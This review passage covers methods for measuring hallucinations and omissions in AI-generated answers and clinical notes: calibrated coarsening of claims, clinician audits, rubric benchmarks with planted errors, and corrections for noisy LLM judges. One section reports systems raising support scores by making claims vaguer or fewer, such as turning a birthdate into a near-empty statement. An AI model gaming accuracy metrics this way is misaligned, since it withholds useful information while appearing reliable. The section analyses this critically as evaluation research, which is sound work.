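In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the system keep the original ("fine") version of each claim, replace it with a single coarser version, or omit it. In their example, the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but not the year, so the coarse version drops the year.

A scorer rates how well the evidence supports each version of a claim, using a language model's judgements and matches of words and names. The system keeps the more specific version if its score passes one threshold. Otherwise, it uses the less specific version if that passes a second threshold, and omits the claim if neither passes.

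A fine claim has a weight of 1, a coarse claim 0.6 and an omitted claim 0. For a draft with m claims, Huang and colleagues calculate:

- Specificity retention = total weight of the expressed claims / m
- Supported specificity = total weight of the supported claims / m
- Utility = supported specificity − (number of unsupported claims expressed / m).

#### Setting the thresholds

To choose the thresholds, they try different pairs on a separate set of labelled claims. For each pair, they count the expressed claims and how many of those are unsupported, then calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. They discard pairs whose bound is 10% or more and choose the remaining pair with the highest utility.

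For example, four unsupported claims out of 100 would pass, because four or fewer would occur only 2.4% of the time if the true rate were 10%. Five would fail, because five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time. A pair with no unsupported claims would need at least 29 expressed claims to pass.

Huang and colleagues call this a conservative rule rather than a full guarantee, because they use the same claims to compare many pairs and to calculate the bound. The limit probably had no effect in their main experiment. Only 7.7% of the claims in the unedited drafts were unsupported, and with 1,000 calibration claims the bound on that rate would be about 9%. Keeping every claim would have met the limit, so the utility score determined the thresholds.

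#### Results on LongFact

The main experiment used the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. The "fixed thresholds" row is for a system with the same three choices but no calibration, and the last row shows the best possible choices if the system knew every support label.

| Method | Claims expressed | Supported, of those expressed | Specificity retention | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
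| Unedited draft | 11,705 | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Whole-answer abstention | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Claim deletion | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| Perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 | 0.936 |

Whole-answer abstention was clearly the worst option, discarding over a third of the content for about the same support rate as claim deletion. The calibrated method's lead over deletion was much smaller and came from its coarse claims, since it kept almost exactly as many fine claims as deletion did. Each coarse claim reduces the total weight by 0.4, so the published figures imply that the calibrated method coarsened about 260 claims, or 2% of the total. About 245 of these were supported and about 15 were not.

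Based on these counts, the calibrated system's utility would be about 0.900 if coarse claims received no credit, slightly below deletion's 0.902, and about 0.921 if they received full credit. With the thresholds unchanged, the calibrated system has higher utility than deletion for any coarse weight above about 0.07, so the ranking does not depend on setting the weight to exactly 0.6.

Most of the roughly 900 unsupported claims had no less specific version that was supported, so even with perfect knowledge, the system could replace only about 250 of them with supported ones. A longer series of versions, like the one Goren and colleagues use, might allow more replacements. Huang and colleagues report no human check of the support labels.

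Three smaller tests used 140 test questions each, with one test drawing on LongFact and two on HotpotQA. Calibration raised specificity retention from 0.59–0.72 to 0.90–0.95, while the support rate fell by less than half a percentage point. These tests compared calibrated thresholds only with fixed ones and with perfect knowledge, so they don't show whether coarsening beats deletion on HotpotQA.

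### Vague claims are easy to support

In the main experiment, the fixed thresholds gave the highest support rate of any usable method. They also coarsened about 2,100 claims, roughly eight times as many as the calibrated thresholds did. A less specific claim is compatible with more possible facts, so it is more likely to be true and easier to guess. Yona and colleagues give the example of guessing "Russia" as the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name.

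*Granuscore* (2026) measures how coarse a text is without needing a reference answer, and a higher score means a coarser text. It found that reference answers were coarser on average for questions that models answered correctly (59.4) than for those they got wrong (45.8).

Making a claim less specific can remove nearly all of its useful information. For an earlier rewriting method, described in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question and wrote claims broad enough to cover more and more of them. Accuracy rose as the claims became broader. They then trained a model on these rewrites and gave it the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. At a moderate confidence setting, the model replaced the date with "in the year 1994", but at a higher setting it wrote "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Their accuracy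 measure deliberately does not penalise generality, so it cannot distinguish the useful first rewrite from the nearly empty second one.

Training for a high support rate can also lead a model to make fewer claims. In their work on rewards for factuality, Chen and colleagues first trained a model on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision. Its average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They later combined the three rewards described earlier. With a small reward for the number of facts, precision was 67.1%, with 32.8 supported facts per answer and a win rate of 51.8%. Making that reward ten times larger raised the number of supported facts to 44.2 but lowered the win rate to 45.7%.

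Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates alongside precision, which shows when a system makes very few claims. One method's precision on general questions was 0.101 when empty answers were scored as zero, but 0.781 when they were excluded. Publishing these figures does not reveal vagueness, because replacing a date with a century leaves the number of claims unchanged.

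Measuring vagueness requires scoring the content of each claim. Yona and colleagues try to exclude trivial answers that anyone could infer from the question, such as "Earth" for a birthplace, although 6% of the examples they checked were still trivial. Huang and colleagues report support, specificity retention and supported specificity together, and warn that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy. Their fixed weight for coarsened claims discourages coarsening everything, because doing so limits utility to 0.6. However, it gives "in 1994" and "in the twentieth century" the same credit, while Goren and colleagues' information score distinguishes them.

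Goren and colleagues also tested whether the edited answers were more useful. In a blind comparison, three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol judged 100 pairs of original and edited answers. The majority verdict favored the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

For GPT-5.2, by contrast, the original was preferred in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited answer in three. In many of those 12 pairs, both answers were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Yet on biographies, GPT-5.2 had the largest improvement over deletion of any model, at 35.6%. A better balance of risk and coverage therefore does not guarantee a more useful answer, particularly when the original already has few errors.

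#### When the missing detail is a dose

None of these methods treats critical claims differently from other claims. In Huang and colleagues' utility score, a fine claim with probability p of being supported has an expected score of 2p − 1, while a coarse claim that is certainly supported scores 0.6. The fine claim scores higher whenever p exceeds 0.8. A system that maximised this score would state an exact dose with a 15% chance of being unsupported, even if a less specific statement that was certainly supported were available.

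UCCR would penalise the unsupported dose, but it cannot show whether making a claim less specific is better than deleting it. If one of four critical claims is unsupported, replacing it with a supported, less specific claim gives a UCCR of 0/4, and deleting it gives 0/3, so the score is zero either way. Only a recall measure that gives credit for less specific claims shows the difference.

Making a claim less specific can also introduce a critical error. In the earlier leaflet example, "kidney patients may take the drug" is less specific than the full advice and follows from it, so it satisfies the rule for selective abstraction, but it omits the half dose. "Kidney patients need a lower dose" is also less specific, but it keeps the warning.

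## Clinicians marking every sentence and clinicians writing rubrics in advance

Many of the labels behind the results so far came from language models. Clinicians can also provide labels, either by marking errors in finished texts or by writing grading criteria before any answer exists. Clinicians who mark finished texts can catch errors that nobody expected, but every new text takes more of their time. Clinicians write criteria only once, and a model can then use them to grade any number of answers, but the criteria cover only what the clinicians thought of.

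### Checking notes against transcripts, and transcripts against notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock primary care consultations. The 18 experiments varied the prompt or the steps around it, and each used 25 transcripts, giving 450 notes in total.

Two doctors checked each note in both directions. They looked for evidence of every note sentence in the transcript, and marked the sentence as a hallucination if they found none. They also went through the transcript and marked each clinically relevant sentence that was missing from the note as an omission. The 191 hallucinations fell into four types:

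- *Fabrication* (82): the transcript contains no such information.
- *Negation* (56): the note contradicts a clinically relevant fact.
- *Contextual* (33): the note mixes unrelated topics.
- *Causality* (20): the note gives a cause for a condition that nobody stated.

The doctors graded an error as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. The article doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed, so readers can't tell how many grades the senior clinician decided.

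The study then estimated the risk from the major errors, using a method from the certification of medical devices. The method combines an error's likelihood with its worst consequence, which is rated on a five-level scale from minor upset to the death of several patients. Likelihood is based on how often the error occurred in 25 notes, and the lowest likelihood category is below 1%. A single occurrence is 4%, so this sample is too small to distinguish a very rare error from one that merely did not occur in it.

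All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first two experiments used prompts from the company's own product. The doctors who marked the notes were volunteers paid £5 per note, but two of the authors reviewed all the annotations and scored the harm.

### Two error rates with different denominators

The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
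|---|---|---|
| Sentences with errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Error rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per sentence checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of them were major. That holds for a single error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. This difference is not apparent in the rates per sentence, because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes.

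The hallucination rate is 1 minus precision, calculated over sentences instead of claims. The omission rate is lower than 1 minus recall because its denominator includes every transcript sentence, even greetings and small talk that no note should contain. If a quarter of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, the 3.45% omission rate would mean that the notes missed 13.8% of the relevant ones.

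UCCR cannot be calculated from these results either, because the doctors graded the severity of errors but did not mark which correct sentences were about something equally serious. The 44% is the share of hallucinations that were major; the share of critical sentences that were hallucinations is unknown.

### What changing the prompt did

The pooled rates mix good and bad versions of the system. In Experiment 5, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and that experiment alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The totals also seem to include human writing, since the paper describes Experiment 17 as a test of clinician-written notes.

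| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: structured prompt with more detailed rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: list of facts first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 6: output in a fixed data format | at most 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11: fixed format with more detailed rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The rules in Experiment 8 required the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to preserve quantities. If the transcript did not give a problem's status, the model had to mark it as unknown. Experiment 11 had similar rules and a fixed set of headings.

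The effect on major omissions is much clearer than the effect on major hallucinations. If two prompts were equally good and five major hallucinations fell between them at random, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time. Chance can't explain the fall from 61 major omissions to none. However, the researchers refined the prompts on the same transcripts they used to count errors, so new consultations might give worse results. Even ignoring that, with no major omissions in 25 notes, the Wilson upper limit for the share of notes with one is 13%.

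Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than human performance, because an earlier study found about one error and four omissions in each human-written note. Their own comparison, in Experiment 17, is less favourable because the clinicians' notes had fewer omissions than the model's, though slightly more hallucinations.

### A severity rate from 19 errors

Nakano and Imura (2026) used the same error types and the same two grades in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a hospital in Kyoto. A commercial AI service had drafted 11 discharge summaries from patients' records, and they checked the drafts before therapists corrected them. They found 19 hallucinations, ten of them major, and one major omission. Most of the hallucinations were contextual, typically an old test result or level of assistance presented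 as current.

The smaller study's share of major hallucinations, 53%, looks higher than the larger study's 44%. However, Wilson intervals calculated here from the published counts show that the smaller study's estimates are very imprecise.

| Errors | Major | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, Asgari and colleagues | 84 of 191 | 44% | 37% to 51% |
| Hallucinations, Nakano and Imura | 10 of 19 | 53% | 32% to 73% |
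| Fabrications only, Nakano and Imura | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| Omissions, Nakano and Imura | 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |

With 19 errors, regrading one changes the share by five percentage points. The two authors, both physical therapists, graded the errors themselves. Together they flagged 24 possible errors and rejected four after discussion. If those four had counted as minor hallucinations, the share would have been 10 of 23, or 43%.

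These intervals are probably too narrow, because eight of the 19 hallucinations came from two summaries, both for patients weakened by long inactivity.

The single omission also needs caution because Nakano and Imura compared each statement in the summary with the records, which is a good way to find hallucinations but a poor way to notice what is missing. In the larger study, the doctors also read the source sentence by sentence. The Kyoto study gives no count of sentences, so it has no error rate to compare with 1.47%, and Nakano and Imura warn against comparing the two studies directly. They also adapted the definition of "major" to include problems with planning rehabilitation and handing patients over to other staff.

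### Planting errors in answers that a rubric will grade

A rubric is a list of criteria written for a question, each worth a number of points. One criterion might add points for telling a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care, and another might subtract points for recommending a harmful drug. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the highest total possible.

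Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether such scores fall when an answer contains a harmful error. They used three benchmarks:

- HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians. The researchers used 500 of them, with an average of about 11 criteria each.
- HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks from clinicians' own work, also with rubrics by physicians but with only about two criteria per task.
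- LiveMedBench collects real cases from the internet, and a model writes its rubrics from reference answers.

OpenAI's o3 answered the questions, and a second model planted one error in each copy of an answer without seeing the rubric. The design resembles the earlier test with planted errors in general-knowledge answers, but it used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, thresholds, treatments and diagnoses, missed contraindications, invented evidence, omissions and overconfidence. Two others were under-triage and over-triage, advice that treats a problem as less or more urgent than it is.

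Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. They applied the test that Asgari and colleagues used for major errors, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error could change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. They always agreed about wrong doses, wrong thresholds and under-triage, but split over most of the invented evidence. In one case, the altered answer attached a fictitious study to a correct figure. One reviewer thought this would not change the patient's treatment, but the other thought it might persuade the patient to accept the treatment.

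Farrow and colleagues report how often the score changed and in which direction, but not by how many points.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The last column is mostly noise, since a planted error should rarely improve an answer. The grader scores the two answers separately and is not fully consistent. When the researchers regraded the same HealthBench pairs with the same model, 13% of the outcomes changed. If noise is as likely to put the original ahead as the altered answer, the errors themselves lowered the score in only about 20% of the HealthBench pairs (31.1 − 11.2) and about 3% of the Professional ones. Two other grading models detected more of the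 errors, but neither scored the original higher in most pairs.

### Why a rubric misses a false claim nobody foresaw

To explain the ties, the researchers had three language models judge whether any of a question's criteria concerned the content that the error changed. For 66% of the altered answers, none did. The table shows seven of the 13 error types on HealthBench. The last column comes from the clinical review, which covered only nine pairs per type.

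| Planted error | Original scored higher | Altered answer scored higher | No relevant criterion | Reviews that called it consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 3.7% | 24% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 5.6% | 45% | 94% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 4.6% | 47% | 94% |
| Omission | 33.6% | 10.6% | 35% | 94% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 11.6% | 72% | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 15.6% | 95% | 50% |
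| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 12.3% | 88% | 100% |

The reviewers called every wrong dose and wrong threshold consequential, but these errors hardly changed the rubric scores. A physician who reads a question about chest pain can write a criterion requiring the answer to mention emergency care, but can't know in advance which drugs an answer will mention. A criterion that gives the correct dose of paracetamol would catch every wrong dose of paracetamol, but not a wrong dose of ibuprofen.

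One of the altered answers, about a child's ear infection, suggested aspirin for pain relief instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen. Aspirin can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. The altered answer would still meet a criterion that rewards advice on pain relief. Only a criterion that mentions aspirin or lists the acceptable drugs would detect the change.

The criteria with positive points serve as a list of usable claims, and the share of their points that an answer earns is a weighted recall. The criteria with negative points resemble the content to avoid on some nugget lists. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which graded Google's AI Overviews with HealthBench rubrics, counted 41,180 criteria, and about 30% of them described content to avoid. But a false claim that no criterion covers does not lower an answer's score.

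HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties, but the extra differences were often noise. When the two scores differed, the original scored higher 88% of the time on questions with the shortest rubrics, but only 68% of the time on those with the longest.

General criteria, such as a requirement that the answer be accurate, apply in principle to any error, but they work only if the grading model detects it. On HealthBench, criteria shared between questions detected wrong treatments almost as well as question-specific ones, but they detected wrong doses and thresholds no better than chance.

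Farrow and colleagues also tried a rubric with one criterion for each of their 13 error types. It flagged 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence and only 1.1% of the originals. But when they replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still flagged 29 of the 30 as invented, along with eight of ten older real studies. The rubric also had a criterion for wrong doses, but the grader detected only 30.8% of them.

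Searching for evidence worked better on errors that the rubrics had missed. The researchers applied a simplified version of SAFE, the web-search metric for long answers, to 380 pairs with tied scores. It found the planted error and labeled it unsupported in about 78% of pairs. But it also labeled the original text unsupported in 55.3% of pairs, and nobody checked how many of those were mistakes by o3.

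### What rubrics still measure well

Rubrics work best for actions that a physician can expect from the question alone. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three types of error: under-triage, wrong treatments and missed contraindications.

Rubrics should also be good at detecting missing content, since their writers have listed what the answer needs. The physicians' rubrics in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical questions, can detect answers that leave out the signs of an emergency or the limits on a drug's dose. Yet when Farrow and colleagues removed an important step or safeguard from an answer, the HealthBench score fell in only a third of cases. For 35% of these omissions, no question-specific criterion covered the missing content.

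Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed their judgements on the 34 criteria that HealthBench uses for more than one question. Its statistical model left 81.8% of the variation in those judgements unexplained. A small difference between two rubric scores may therefore depend on who graded the answers.

### Scoring a report by its resemblance to another

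Some automatic metrics score a generated report by how closely it resembles one that a clinician wrote, without using a list of criteria or a reader. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of these metrics on chest X-ray reports. A model rewrote parts of real reports to create 400 pairs, and clinicians checked them. Half contained a clinically significant error, such as a 3 cm mass that became 9 cm. The other half contained a harmless change, such as a breathing tube described as 0.9 cm from a landmark instead of within 1 cm.

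A good metric would give low scores to the first half and high scores to the second. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the nine.

| Metric | What it compares | Significant error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words and phrases | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | Word sequences | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, estimated by a language model | 97.3 | 93.0 |
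| RadGraph-F1 | Medical terms and their relations | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| CheXbert-F1 | Labels for 14 chest conditions | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | Errors that a language model finds | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Seven of the nine metrics gave higher average scores to the reports with significant errors. Only CheXbert-F1 and GREEN gave them lower average scores, and GREEN's difference was just half a point.

The test's design partly explains the reversed order. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors but often cut it from the pairs with harmless changes, so a metric that counts shared words will favour the pairs with significant errors. They cut the text so that harmless changes would not score well merely because the rest of the report matched, but this makes the two columns hard to compare.

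The high scores in the first column are a problem even without that comparison. Reports with a significant error in a size or distance averaged 99.1 on BERTScore. Changing one digit in a long report leaves nearly all the text the same, so a score based on similarity barely changes, however much the digit matters to the patient.

Developers often validate these metrics against radiologists' error counts, but those counts are unreliable. Li and colleagues reanalysed an existing set of reports in which six radiologists had counted significant and insignificant errors in six categories. The average correlation between pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors, depending on the category and the set of reports. For insignificant errors, it was never above 0.33 and was sometimes slightly negative.

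## Checking automatic flags against experts

Clinicians have time to check only a small part of what a system writes. Many evaluators therefore use a language model to check the claims, and they count each flagged claim as an error, often without having an expert check the flags. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) reviewed every flag by hand and found that fewer than half marked a true hallucination.

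### An audit of 606 flags

The study used 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). GPT-5.4 answered them from memory, without seeing the guidelines. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved guideline passages, labelling it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times.

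The researchers ran this process three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines. Before any rewriting, the verifier refuted 606 claims. Many repeated a claim from another run or search method, so the 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims.

| Audit label | Meaning | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 (47%) | 59 |
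| Verifier error | The claim is consistent with the guideline | 235 (39%) | 75 |
| Deviation between sources | Another source bears the claim out, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 (8%) | 18 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 |

Repeated flags were more often right, so the share of true hallucinations is lower among distinct claims, at 59 of 160, or 37%.

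Whether the flags in the last two rows are wrong depends on their purpose. If the aim is to find claims that the chosen evidence does not support, those flags are correct even when the claims are true, and 371 of the 606 flags (61%) are correct. Masimov and colleagues treat version mismatches inconsistently, excluding them from true hallucinations but counting them as genuine errors in final answers.

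An author who is a practising internist reviewed all 62 distinct claims first labelled as true hallucinations and moved three to another category, but the paper doesn't describe a similar review of the claims labelled as verifier errors. GPT-5.4, given the same claims and passages, also judged the claim refuted in 113 of the 235 flags that the audit called verifier errors. If the audit was wrong about all 113, the share of true hallucinations would be 66% instead of 47%.

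Most of the true hallucinations were small departures from the guideline. Of the 59 distinct ones, 25 (42.4%) were errors in a numeric threshold, such as a cut-off or dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, six applied a statement to the wrong group of patients, and six cited a part of the guideline that does not contain the claim. Many of these would count as critical claims because of their subject, but the study did not grade their potential for harm.

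### How the audit changed the comparisons

The four search methods checked the same initial answers, so any difference in the number of flags comes from the checking. The table shows the flags before and after the audit.

| Guideline text searched | Flags | True hallucinations | Share of flags | Distinct errors found, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables and sections | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
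| Smaller pieces | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Smaller pieces, relevant guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Smaller pieces, relevant section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

The third method raised the most flags, but after the audit the fourth had the most confirmed errors. These differences are small, since each share has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and repeated flags make that margin wider. The larger problem is that the same answers received between 141 and 157 flags, depending on the method. If these counts had come from four different systems, a reader would probably have taken the one with 141 flags to be the most accurate.

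False flags also damaged the answers. Of the 75 distinct claims the verifier refuted by mistake, 15 were wrong after rewriting. The researchers counted 49 genuine errors among the claims the verifier still refuted in the final answers, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

### Errors that the verifier accepted

An audit of flags cannot find errors that the verifier missed, so the internist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. They came from a sample of 300 that GPT-5.4 had already rechecked. The internist judged all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and found three wrong, then judged 89 of the other 289 and found two wrong. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

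(11/300 × 3/11) + (289/300 × 2/89) = 3.2%,

with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. The simple average, 5 of 100, would be too high because it gives too much weight to the disputed claims. The missed errors resembled the flagged ones. One threshold for a fast atrial rhythm, for example, was 175 beats per minute instead of 170, in two different answers.

At this rate, Masimov and colleagues estimate that the verifier missed about 452 errors among the 14,274 claims it accepted. Adding the 284 true hallucinations it flagged gives a total of about 736 errors, of which it caught 39%. Given the interval for the missed errors, that share could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

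The study correctly warns, as its main caution, that trusting the verifier would overstate the hallucinations detected by about a factor of two. But the 606 flags may still be fewer than the total number of errors, because missed errors offset false flags. Given the interval, the total could be from about 380 to 1,250, so the flag count could be too high or too low.

It also makes the study's best result look less impressive. The paper reports genuine errors in only 32 of 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, but this counts only claims that the verifier still refuted. The researchers prompt the model to leave accepted claims unchanged when it rewrites an answer, so most missed errors would remain. The projected 452 missed errors come to almost one for every four answers. Even the low estimate of 95 is nearly double the 49 errors that the researchers counted.

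A single run of the process flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. The paper attributes the difference to the models' randomness. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so a run may have missed some hallucinations because its answer didn't contain them.

### Why most flags can be wrong when errors are rare

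A checker's accuracy has two parts: sensitivity, the share of unsupported claims it flags, and specificity, the share of supported claims it leaves unflagged. The share of its flags that are correct is a separate measure, which also depends on how common unsupported claims are.

If 2% of 10,000 claims are unsupported, a checker with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 180 of the 200 unsupported claims and 490 of the 9,800 supported ones. Only 27% of the 670 flagged claims are unsupported. Counting every flagged claim as unsupported would give an error rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

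The cardiology verifier shows the same effect. If a flag counts as false whenever the claim is not a true hallucination, the verifier wrongly flagged only about 2% of correct claims, but these made up more than half of its flags.

Flags are much more reliable when errors are common. SourceCheckup, an automatic system that checks whether medical answers are supported by the web pages they cite, found about 31% of statements unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with web search. The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors confirmed 105 of 110 such flags. At an error rate of 31%, even the checker in the example above would have about 89% of its flags correct.

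A check with very high specificity can also work for rare errors. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* describes an audit that searched databases for 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 as fabricated. Three reviewers put its precision at 91%, which implies about 360 false flags, or fewer than four per million references. But checking whether a paper exists is far easier than judging whether a passage supports a dose. The validation also did not measure how many fabricated references the search missed.

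### Correcting the error rate

If the checker's sensitivity and specificity are known, an evaluator can work backwards from the flagged rate. Flags come from unsupported claims that the checker catches and supported claims that it flags by mistake, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

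true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 0.02, the correct rate.

When errors are rare, a small mistake in the specificity has a large effect on the estimated true rate. With the same 6.7% of claims flagged, a specificity of 0.96 would give a true rate of 3.1%, 0.94 would give 0.8%, and 0.93 would give a negative rate. To estimate a specificity near 0.95 to within one percentage point, experts would have to label about 1,800 supported claims. Estimating sensitivity requires unsupported claims, and a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about 20.

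The correction also fails if the checker performs differently on the new claims. A checker that catches invented drugs may miss a threshold that is off by 5, so its sensitivity falls when a better system makes subtler mistakes. The formula corrects only the overall rate and cannot identify which of the 670 flagged claims are the 180 unsupported ones.

Many published rates lack the information needed to correct them. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% to 37% of model judgements about the quality of clinical trials were hallucinations. GPT-5 was the only judge, and the paper reports no expert check of its verdicts. GPT-5 was given up to five short passages from each trial report, and a judgement counted as a hallucination if those passages did not support it. Giving GPT-5 fewer passages raised the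 rate, so some judgements counted as hallucinations may have had support elsewhere in the report.

### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic ones

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference. That method measures the judge's average error on a small sample labelled by experts and subtracts it from the judge's result on all the claims:

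estimate = judge's rate on all claims + (experts' rate − judge's rate) on the expert sample.

Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of 10,000 claims. Experts label another 500 claims, drawn at random from the same system's answers, and find 10 unsupported (2.0%). The judge flags 34 of those 500 (6.8%). The estimated rate of unsupported claims is 6.7% + 2.0% − 6.8% = 1.9%.

On average, this estimate equals the experts' rate however poor the judge is, but a poor judge makes it less precise. In this example, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge, because the 500 expert labels alone give a 95% margin of about ±1.2 percentage points, and adding the judge's labels widens it to about ±2.0. The margin widens because false flags outnumber real errors, so they add more random variation than the extra claims remove. Giving the judge's labels less weight avoids this, but even the best weight, about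 0.27, narrows the margin only to ±1.1 points.

The same judge would be much more useful if 30% of claims were unsupported. Combining 500 expert labels with the judge's labels on 10,000 claims would then be as informative as having about 1,400 expert labels alone. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves the most expert time where errors are common, but they are usually rare among a good system's critical claims.

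The expert sample must also resemble the claims being measured. Suppose an evaluator calibrated the judge on older answers in which 30% of claims were unsupported. The judge would flag 30.5% of all claims in that sample, only half a point too many. Subtracting half a point from the 6.7% flag rate in the new answers gives 6.2%, about three times the true rate of 2%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 2% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for this reason, but notes that its estimates may vary more than those from other methods.

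### How well automatic labels match doctors' labels

The evidence from SourceCheckup is fairly favourable to automatic checking. For the preprint, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdict matched the doctors' majority on 88.0% of the pairs, while any two doctors agreed on 85.2% on average.

These figures don't show that GPT-4 was better than a doctor, because a majority verdict is less variable than an individual's. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors on 85%, 88% and 81% of the pairs, an average of 84.7%, which is about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. According to one passage in the preprint, the doctors scored whether GPT-4's decision was correct, so they may have seen its verdicts, which could have raised the agreement.

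The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. About 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. That rate is high enough that moderate errors by the checker would not change the conclusion that the citations are unreliable.

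*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 compared on raw agreement, LLM judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Ten studies that reported Cohen's kappa had a median of 0.78. Agreement was higher on tasks with precise criteria than on open-ended ones such as rating counselling.

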